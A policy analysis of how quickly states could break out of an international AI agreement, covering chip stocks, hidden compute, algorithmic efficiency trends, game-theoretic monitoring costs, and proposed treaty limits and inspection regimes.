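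Inference usually needs much less communication between chips than training does. A copy of a model answering customers may run on one server or a few, and it doesn't need to communicate with the other copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow link to the outside could still serve text efficiently, yet be of little use in a large training run. A company that buys chips only to run finished models can save money on the network. A government that later seizes those chips gets machines with high rated speed but poor connections, a weakness that a count of H100-equivalents doesn't show.

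Inference hardware can still help in a breakout, because reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on inference. A state improving an open-weight model could use inference chips for a good part of the work. They are much less help to a state that has to train a large new model from scratch.

Location also matters, because chips spread across many sites are harder to combine. Suppose the full-industry state's million chips sit in fifty equal sites that can't work together. Each site then has 20,000 chips, the same as the builder's whole stock, and needs 2.3 years for the run that the formula gives as 17 days. The true figure lies somewhere in between, because real fleets are less evenly spread and developers are getting better at using several sites together. The largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000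 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilization, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 24 days on its own.

### What diversion costs and who would notice

Most AI chips are already in use, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that use is not for the leading frontier developers. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, about half of them according to third-party estimates for mid-2025. Smaller language-model companies, video and image generators, robotics and biology account for some of the rest.

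A government that takes these chips for a training run has to stop the work they were doing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the 45,000 chip-years of a run the size of Grok 4's would cost at most about $2.3 billion in lost rent. The true figure is probably lower, because Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The cost is the same for a state with 200,000 chips as for one with a million, since the run needs the same number of chip-years. Few large governments would give up an important military programme to save this amount.

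Keeping the run secret would be harder. If the full-industry state used all its chips for the training run, its chatbots, cloud services and advertising systems would be down for more than two weeks. If it used only a fifth of them, the services could continue, but the run would take 83 days and customers would face a shortage. They would probably notice, because compute is already scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Other governments would still have to distinguish a shortage caused by a secret programme from an ordinary one in a fast-growing market.

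A state can avoid much of this by taking chips from research. An AI developer's research cluster serves no customers, so only people inside the company would notice its loss. Of the four states, only the full-industry state has many research chips. The formula gives about 130 days for a run like Grok 4's on the dedicated training cluster of 128,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Using that cluster would interrupt no commercial service.

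### Where the world's AI compute is

The United States still has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, according to a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG. The chart, which credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union's share below 5% and the rest of the world's at 5%.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing stock at about 11% by electric power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work for the same power. Five per cent is roughly a million H100-equivalents, the number assumed for the full-industry state. With the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's estimate, the final run would in theory take six days instead of 17.

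Most countries resemble the buyer. Oxford researchers cited in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large connected data centres) with AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware suitable for training.

That may change quickly. Europe 2031 lists plans for gigawatt-scale sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 gigawatts, compared with about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2026. Developers may never build some of them, but the largest Emirati plan alone is for 5 gigawatts. With as many chips per gigawatt as New Carlisle, that site would have about three million H100-equivalents, more than the full-industry state.

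### What a national project could pool

Berg and Ho's July 2025 estimate for the United States gives some idea of how far a government could concentrate compute. They imagined a project that pools private companies' chips and spends the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. At Apollo's 0.8%, that would have been about $244 billion a year at the time. They concluded that the project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 400 times the size of Grok 4's.

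They thought chips would be a tighter limit than electricity. The 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of others.

The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and most of the gain comes from more than two years of buying new chips. It is therefore a poor guide to latency, which concerns what a state can do with equipment it already has. Berg and Ho also estimate the gain from pooling alone. If the project added no power and used the same share of its chips for the largest run as companies do now, it would still have four to five times the compute of the largest private effort. They expect this would bring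 scaling forward by about a year.

More recent figures suggest that pooling would achieve slightly more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the biggest user among the frontier developers, had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). If American companies held three-quarters of the 12 to 16 million then running, they had five to seven times as many as OpenAI.

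Commercial spending has overtaken part of Berg and Ho's forecast. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. That would take total sales past 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Even with only half of the total, the United States would then have more than 27 million, a year earlier than forecast. Yet the largest known training run is no bigger than it was in the summer of 2025. A commercial industry seems to use much of its new compute to serve customers, run experiments and train many separate models, and a government that wanted one enormous run would have to overrule it.

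Berg and Ho mention that a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips and that demand from such a project would raise prices. They also write about the country whose companies own most of the world's AI compute. In other countries, the chips may belong to foreign companies.

### Foreign owners

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which Richardson and colleagues used as a rough measure of compute. Among projects described as AI projects, the American share by value was 56%. Companies from the host country operated 11% of all projects by value and 19% of the AI projects.

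These numbers are approximate. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value, and they think they underestimated Chinese companies' share. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest deals in the Persian Gulf. But they are probably right that many countries have large data centres without controlling what happens inside them.

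The foreign operator's own government can give it orders. American and Chinese laws can both compel companies to hand over data they store abroad. An American government that could make Anthropic withdraw its models could presumably also order a cloud company to shut out a customer. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim to a data centre doesn't guarantee control of it, which also depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

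The Gulf deals vary in who owns and operates the chips. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), Microsoft runs its own cloud system inside data centres owned by G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government. A preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies working there. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN, by contrast, planned to own and operate its first 18,000 Nvidia chips itself. Negotiations were still under way when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

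Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore have very different breakout times. A breakout on machines that Microsoft operates would be close to impossible without Microsoft's knowledge. HUMAIN could start a run on its own chips, and the United States would have to rely on inspection rights or some other means to find out.

An open breakout is harder to judge. The host could send soldiers to the data centres, and the owner could respond by locking the control software, withdrawing its engineers and refusing to supply parts. It is unknown how long the host's own engineers would take to get the machines working again, since no government appears to have tried. Chavez warns that without clear legal agreements, a host's sovereignty over the buildings and equipment may eventually outweigh American influence. Revoking an export licence stops future shipments but doesn't recover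 chips already delivered.

A government that buys a "sovereign" product from a foreign company may still depend on that company. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that name. It found that the products give governments more control over infrastructure and data, but often only change the form of their dependence on the supplier.

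Foreign ownership can also help a state that is short of chips, because it can rent them abroad, as Chinese companies do. In principle, it could rent enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's for $2.3 billion or less, about 5% of Estonia's annual GDP. But it would need the equivalent of 90,000 chips for six months, a request that would be hard to overlook and that both the foreign company and its government could refuse.

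### A stock that a state can't renew

Even a government that owns its chips depends on very few suppliers for more. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. China has its own chip designer in Huawei, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China illegally through Malaysia.

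An embargo would do little to stop a single training run, because a state that can finish in 17 or 83 days uses the chips it already has. It would have more effect later. Berg and Ho write off the value of AI chips over four years, and frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and the host could not buy more chips, its 83-day frontier run would take a little over a year by next October and almost six years by the October after that. The full-industry state's 17 days would become 83 days and then more than a year. An agreement that froze the frontier would also stop this increase in training time.

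Losing its suppliers could still deter a state that wants to remain a leading AI power, but it would matter much less to a government that wants one particular model or expects to get what it is fighting for before its chips are out of date.

### Which of the four states have compute latency

The buyer has none. Its training time would fall from 45 years to 4.5 for a model the size of Claude Sonnet 4, and it could shorten that further only by renting or buying chips from companies that other governments can influence.

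The builder has latency for older or smaller models. It could train something the size of Sonnet 4 in under three months if its chips are in one place, and could improve an open-weight model sooner. But a run like Grok 4's would take it more than two years, not counting experiments, which gives other governments plenty of time to notice and respond.

The host's position depends on who runs its data centres. If foreign companies run them, the host has no realistic covert route. In an open breakout, it might lose the use of half its chips during the takeover, which would stretch the final run to 165 days. If its own state company runs them, the host is much closer to the full-industry state, though it is short of people who have trained large models.

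Only the full-industry state clearly has compute latency. It has enough chips, its own companies operate them, and some of the chips are already used together for training. If those companies had done the necessary experiments, the final training run would take between 17 days with the whole fleet and 83 days with a fifth of it. If they still had to do experiments that used three times as much compute as the run, the experiments and the run together would take between 66 days and eleven months.

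## How latency grows when an agreement freezes the frontier

A state cut off from new chips falls behind because frontier training runs keep growing, which is why the host's 83 days would become more than a year after twelve months of embargo. An agreement that stops frontier development removes this penalty. Frontier training runs stop growing, but companies keep buying chips and finding more efficient ways to train models, so each year of ordinary commercial growth brings other states closer to the frozen frontier.

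### A moving target and a fixed one

The builder, with its 20,000 H100-equivalents, needs about 827 days, or 2.3 years, for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If its fleet grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the operations needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, each year of a freeze cuts the training time to a twelfth. The run would take 69 days after one year and less than six days after two.

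The same growth doesn't help if the frontier keeps moving, because the leaders use the better methods too and spend the savings on stronger models. The largest runs then set the target. They have been growing about fivefold a year, so a fleet that grows only fourfold falls behind. After two years, the builder's time has risen from 2.3 years to 3.5.

| State | Today | Moving frontier, after two years | Frozen frontier, after one year | Frozen frontier, after two years |
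| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | 45 years | 71 years | 3.8 years | 115 days |
| The builder | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 69 days | 6 days |
| The host | 83 days | 129 days | 7 days | 14 hours |
| The full-industry state | 17 days | 26 days | 33 hours | 3 hours |

The shortest times in the table understate breakout time because they leave out the months of work before and after the final run. The buyer would also have to find people who have trained a large model. A long freeze therefore makes chips matter less and experienced people matter more, which reverses the order of the obstacles that the buyer and the host face today.

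Fourfold growth is close to the recent trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which multiply to 3.75-fold. A freeze could slow spending, since companies buy some of their chips to train bigger models, but demand from ordinary customers would probably keep growing.

### How fast compute needs fall

The threefold yearly fall in operations is much less certain. It comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of the main training stage of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates for training are higher.

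Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on a composite benchmark from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. He expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

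A newer figure is much lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But his main source measures the fall in compute needed to run a model at a given capability level, while a breakout depends mostly on the compute needed to train one.

These numbers are uncertain because few developers publish their training compute, so each trend line rests on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. More likely, OpenAI was better than xAI at using its chips. Progress also looks faster than it is because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and because when a developer distils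 a small model from a large one, researchers usually count only the compute for the small one.

Scher's results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the score, and a critic commenting on his post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models the critic thought were distorting it, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still expected the true rate to be lower than Scher's but agreed that threefold was too low.

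Scher's method suits a freeze in one respect. He measures catch-up, or how soon somebody can reach an existing level of capability with less compute, which is what a state breaking out of a freeze would be trying to do. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because followers can distil from stronger models. But followers in 2023–2025 could learn from models well above the level they were trying to reach, while under a freeze the best available model would be no better than the target. The 2023–2025 rate of catch-up is therefore probably too high for a long freeze, though nobody has observed one.

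The table repeats the builder's calculation for several rates. The first two columns of times assume the builder gets no new chips, and the last two assume fourfold growth.

| Yearly fall in operations | No new chips, one year | No new chips, two years | Fourfold growth, one year | Fourfold growth, two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 413 days | 207 days | 103 days | 13 days |
| 3-fold | 276 days | 92 days | 69 days | 6 days |
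| 10-fold | 83 days | 8 days | 21 days | 12 hours |
| 20-fold | 41 days | 2 days | 10 days | 3 hours |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a builder with no new chips would halve its training time every year.

### Smaller runs are easier to hide

Falling compute needs also make a covert breakout easier. Finishing a training run like Grok 4's in six months takes about 90,000 H100s today. If compute needs fall threefold each year, the same run would take 30,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. If they fall tenfold each year, it would take 9,000 after one year.

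Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large uses chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a twelve-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the estimate is for sites whose operators are not hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

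An agreement that limits the size of training runs therefore has to keep lowering its limit, which means monitoring smaller and smaller sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the end point as a dangerous model that somebody could train on a single consumer graphics chip. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would take a little over ten years before a single H100 could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in six months. If it fell tenfold a year, it would take five. It is unknown whether the fall could continue that far, because any given capability must require some minimum amount of compute.

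### Limits on chips and on research

An agreement could slow this by limiting either the growth of the fleet or the research that makes training cheaper.

Limits on chips are the more practical of the two. Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track every new one and, in the worst case, halt production. If production stopped and the operations needed fell threefold within a year, the builder would then need 276 days instead of 69.

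A freeze might also slow the fall itself. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains to a couple of methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI concludes that rapid software progress may be hard to sustain unless training runs keep growing, and a freeze would stop that growth. The evidence is mixed, though, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason, and a developer could keep improving its data during a freeze.

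Limits on research are harder to enforce, and their effect is harder to predict. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which works less well if they move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute needs.

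AI systems could make either kind of limit less effective by doing the research themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this could quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Tadepalli's model suggests that a freeze would at least weaken the effect. In his model, AI progress can accelerate without more chips or researchers only if AI both takes over a growing share of research tasks and does them with less and less compute. If a freeze stops AI from taking over new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. Progress would then slow but not stop, though the model doesn't cover what happens if developers find ways to extend existing AI systems to new tasks.

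### Compute growth and the time to catch up

Other governments need to know how long they would have to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The calculation tests Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese pause. A leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because less diffuses from the leader to the follower as the gap closes.

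If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, Gan's formula for this is simple. Let u be the contribution of diffusion at the moment the leader halts, divided by the contribution of the follower's own research. Then:

Catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, the ratio of the time needed to close a lead to the length of that lead is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or 2.0. A six-month lead then takes twelve months to close.

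In the full model, research speeds up as compute grows. Gan assumes the stock of compute doubles every six months, the same fourfold yearly growth as in the builder's example. Returns to research diminish, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast.

During a pause that both countries respect, neither gains any capability, so the gap stays the same, but the follower keeps accumulating chips. If it breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months.

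Gan defines the leader's response window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A leader that discovered a breakout ten months after it began would be in time if the follower had started on the first day of the pause, but more than a month too late if the follower had started a year later.

### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The answer depends on what each outcome is worth to them, and Gan chose these values for the example:

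- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances in secret without a response
- 1.0 each if both race
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances

Monitoring detects a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month and reduces each country's payoff by 27m. If the response window is w months, a cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). An undetected cheat gets a payoff of 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1.0, the payoff from a race.

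Cheating has no advantage if 1.0 + 2.2 · e^(−mw) is at most 2.5. This holds when mw is at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383, so a shorter window w requires more monitoring m.

Each country must also prefer the monitored pause to a race. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so 27m can't exceed 1.5, and m can't exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months.

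| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.9 months. By month 24, the pause is worth less than an open race, which is valued at 1.0, so neither country would agree to another round. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, the countries would never begin cooperating.

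Deterring a breakout requires less monitoring than preventing one. With just enough monitoring to deter, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting through the window undetected. By Gan's formula, holding that chance to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, at a cost of about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

### What the date depends on

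Month 18.9 is the result of a scenario, not a forecast, and it shifts a lot when the inputs change. The lag and the catch-up time are assumed rather than measured, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. His paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output.

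| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects to win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |
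| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

Some of these changes seem more realistic than the original example. Gan's follower depends heavily on diffusion, and its own research goes only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States. For a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute and no diffusion, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of 8.7 months at the start, which drops below 6.9 after about five months. Any diffusion would make it drop below 6.9 sooner.

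The model also leaves out falling compute needs during the pause. If permitted civilian research cuts the compute needed for training to a third each year, and we count that saving as extra compute, the follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. That is close to the sixteenfold growth in the row where compute doubles every three months, so cooperation would end a good deal closer to month 11 than to month 19.

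Other assumptions make the agreement look more fragile than it may be. Gan counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. Yet in the same model, a leader that does not respond to the breakout and restarts only on schedule, after three years, still reaches AI that surpasses the best human experts before the follower does. If only that race matters, the breakout gains the follower nothing decisive. A shrinking response window matters most if a country can use a temporary lead at once, for instance to attack.

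The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. In Gan's model of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the example. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than join a race, so the follower would have no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

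In Gan's model, a follower needs less time to break out the longer the agreement lasts, because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also held each country's compute constant, a follower that broke out in the third year would need just as long as one that broke out on the first day. But such an agreement would no longer leave the civilian industry free to grow.

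## Where an agreement could separate permitted from forbidden AI work

Freezing every country's stock of chips would stop latency from growing, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include even a cap on chip production. An agreement that lets the industry keep its chips and buy more has to separate the work it permits from the work it forbids. Negotiators could draw that line by the size of a training run, the location of the chips, the kind of activity or the end use. Most drafts combine several of these.

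The fourth premise of the argument for unavoidable latency is that no rule separating permitted from forbidden AI work can remove a state's ability to break out unless it also removes the civilian industry. Whether this is true depends largely on whether the state breaks out secretly or openly. Inspections can make a secret programme slow and easy to detect, but a state that breaks out openly can expel the inspectors and keep its chips, engineers and models.

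### Limits on the size of a training run

The lowest limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher helped write. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all training above 10^24 operations. Companies would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23. The drafters call these numbers guesses. The head of a technical agency could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which both governments would have to agree.

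The ban starts at 1/500 of the compute Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. It would also have stopped some well-known open-weight models, since training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Under this rule, companies could keep selling the models they had when the agreement began. They could also train small models for particular jobs, such as driving cars, which the draft treaty explicitly exempts from its research restrictions. They could not train successors to their best models, so frontier developers would have to rely on products that slowly went out of date. Firms that adapt existing models could use up to 10^23 operations, which would take a hundred H100s running at 35% of their rated speed about a month. That is plenty for a specialised assistant but probably not for the heavy reinforcement learning that leading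 developers now do. The drafters accept that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt financial markets.

Inspectors would have to monitor the chips while they run, because a finished training run leaves nothing missing for a later inventory to detect. The full-industry state could reach 10^24 operations in 48 minutes using all of its million H100-equivalents, or in a little over three days using 1% of them. Monthly inspections would miss either run. The draft treaty therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, in the hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do some of the monitoring.

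Nobody could react within 48 minutes, but nobody would need to, because the limit is far below the frontier. The same state would still need 17 days for a run the size of Grok 4's. A low limit therefore restricts industry in exchange for giving other governments time to respond.

Other proposals make the opposite choice. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one sets its ban at 10^25 operations, and two set it at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. A ban at 10^27 would barely restrict companies today, since it is twice the largest run that Epoch AI lists. It would also let a state match today's frontier and could only stop it from going much further. A state that then broke out would start with engineers who had just finished a run close to the limit.

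The stricter limit reduces latency somewhat. The 17-day estimate for the full-industry state is based on its companies having already done the experiments for a frontier model as part of their normal business. A ban at 10^24 operations would make the large experiments illegal. If the state had to do them after breaking out, and they took three times as much compute as the final run, the breakout would take 66 days. This gain is modest, and it shrinks if training methods keep improving. If the operations needed fell threefold each year, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as Grok 4 after 5.7 years. If they fell tenfold each year, it would take 2.7 years.

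### Keeping the chips in inspected sites

A limit on the size of training runs is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft treaty would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. The rule would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, so many universities and small companies would have to move their machines to a monitored facility or rent computing time in one.

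The cap is low to limit how much training anyone can do unobserved. Sixteen H100s at 50% of their rated speed perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15, useful operations a second. They would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations and about 2,000 years for a run like Grok 4's. The table gives the same calculation for larger unmonitored fleets, generously assuming that all the chips in each fleet can work together.

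| Unmonitored H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 500,000 | 1.1 hours | 23 days |

The cap works less well for the post-training limit of 10^23 operations, which 16 chips would reach in about five months. Both the table and the cap depend on the assumption that inspectors have found the larger fleets.

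Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an agreement into controlling new chips, keeping monitored chips to permitted work, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They are fairly optimistic about new chips because so few companies are involved, including TSMC, the only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments can track every new chip from the factory to an inspected site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

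Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because there are more small sites to check than large ones. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts.

Records of sales and ownership narrow the search for hidden clusters. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Smuggling is one source of untracked chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million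 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Court cases and press investigations account for only about 300,000 of them.

Many of the chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary companies that have no reason to publish what they buy, and would appear in a declaration if the law required one. But these numbers are far above 16, so a government could not be very confident at the outset that its rival had declared everything.

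Inspection is easier at declared sites because inspectors know where to look. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could immediately count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave the building. Checking what the chips compute is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for two states that don't trust each other's electronics. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic between servers, and a sealed environment repeats the computations to check the operator's account of them. It then releases a report in a format both sides agreed in advance. The two sides can inspect the analogue parts by hand, and neither has to trust a digital component made by the other.

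*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which covers the same design, sets a realistic standard. Any cheating should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and the system should not make the data centre easier to spy on.

### A hidden project and a growing industry

Whether a given amount of cheating matters depends on what everyone else is doing. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, lets the industry inside the inspected sites keep growing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

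Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can visit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models there and sell them. The models must stay below a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause these increases with the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted people.

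Companies would lose much less than under the draft treaty. They could keep making better models, but no faster than the ceiling allowed, and they would have to let a foreign government's auditors into their data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives the cost of the first monitoring equipment as single-digit billions of dollars. After that, monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he has some stake in its success.

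Alexander reports the project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, around half of which are used for AI research and development. The secret project then has 0.25% of the world total. This is lower than 1.5% because the 1.5% is a share of the chips that exist when the agreement begins, before the legal stock has grown.

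Half a million chips would be a large fleet today, able to repeat Grok 4's training run in 23 days under the table's assumptions. In the scenario, however, the legal developers have about 200 times as much compute for research, and the secret project falls steadily behind them. To succeed, the secret project has to both stay hidden and move fast enough. In a blog post, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at under 10%.

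*Additional research for Plan A* describes the project's work on secret programmes as a best guess, on which team members had different intuitions. The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic next to the public evidence. The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China alone. Governments with access to sales records and intelligence agencies should do better than researchers working from public sources, but nobody knows how much better.

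One reader of the project's blog objected that China might accept the agreement and run a secret project anyway, because slowing the United States would benefit China even if the project failed. That benefit is a stronger reason to sign than to cheat, since China would get the same slowdown by complying, without the risk of exposure.

Plan A can tolerate a substantial hidden fleet of chips, but the draft treaty cannot, because it stops the legal industry from advancing. A secret project with half a million chips would then have no stronger competitor and would not need to hurry. The draft treaty therefore sets a much lower cap and aims to find nearly every cluster.

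Plan A does much less about open breakout. Suppose a country had 5% of the 200 million chips, about the share that the full-industry state has now. Its ten million chips could do a run the size of Grok 4's in about 40 hours. That run would no longer be at the frontier by then, but the country would also have engineers who had recently trained the best legal models. Plan A relies on each side knowing that the other could break out just as quickly, rather than on making breakout slow. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which would suit China because China is behind.

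### Running models, training them and doing research

An agreement could also divide AI work by activity. The simplest version would allow inference and forbid training. Companies could keep selling every existing AI product and serve as many customers as their chips allowed. But they could no longer make new models, or use further training to fix faults in old ones or teach them about events after their training data ended.

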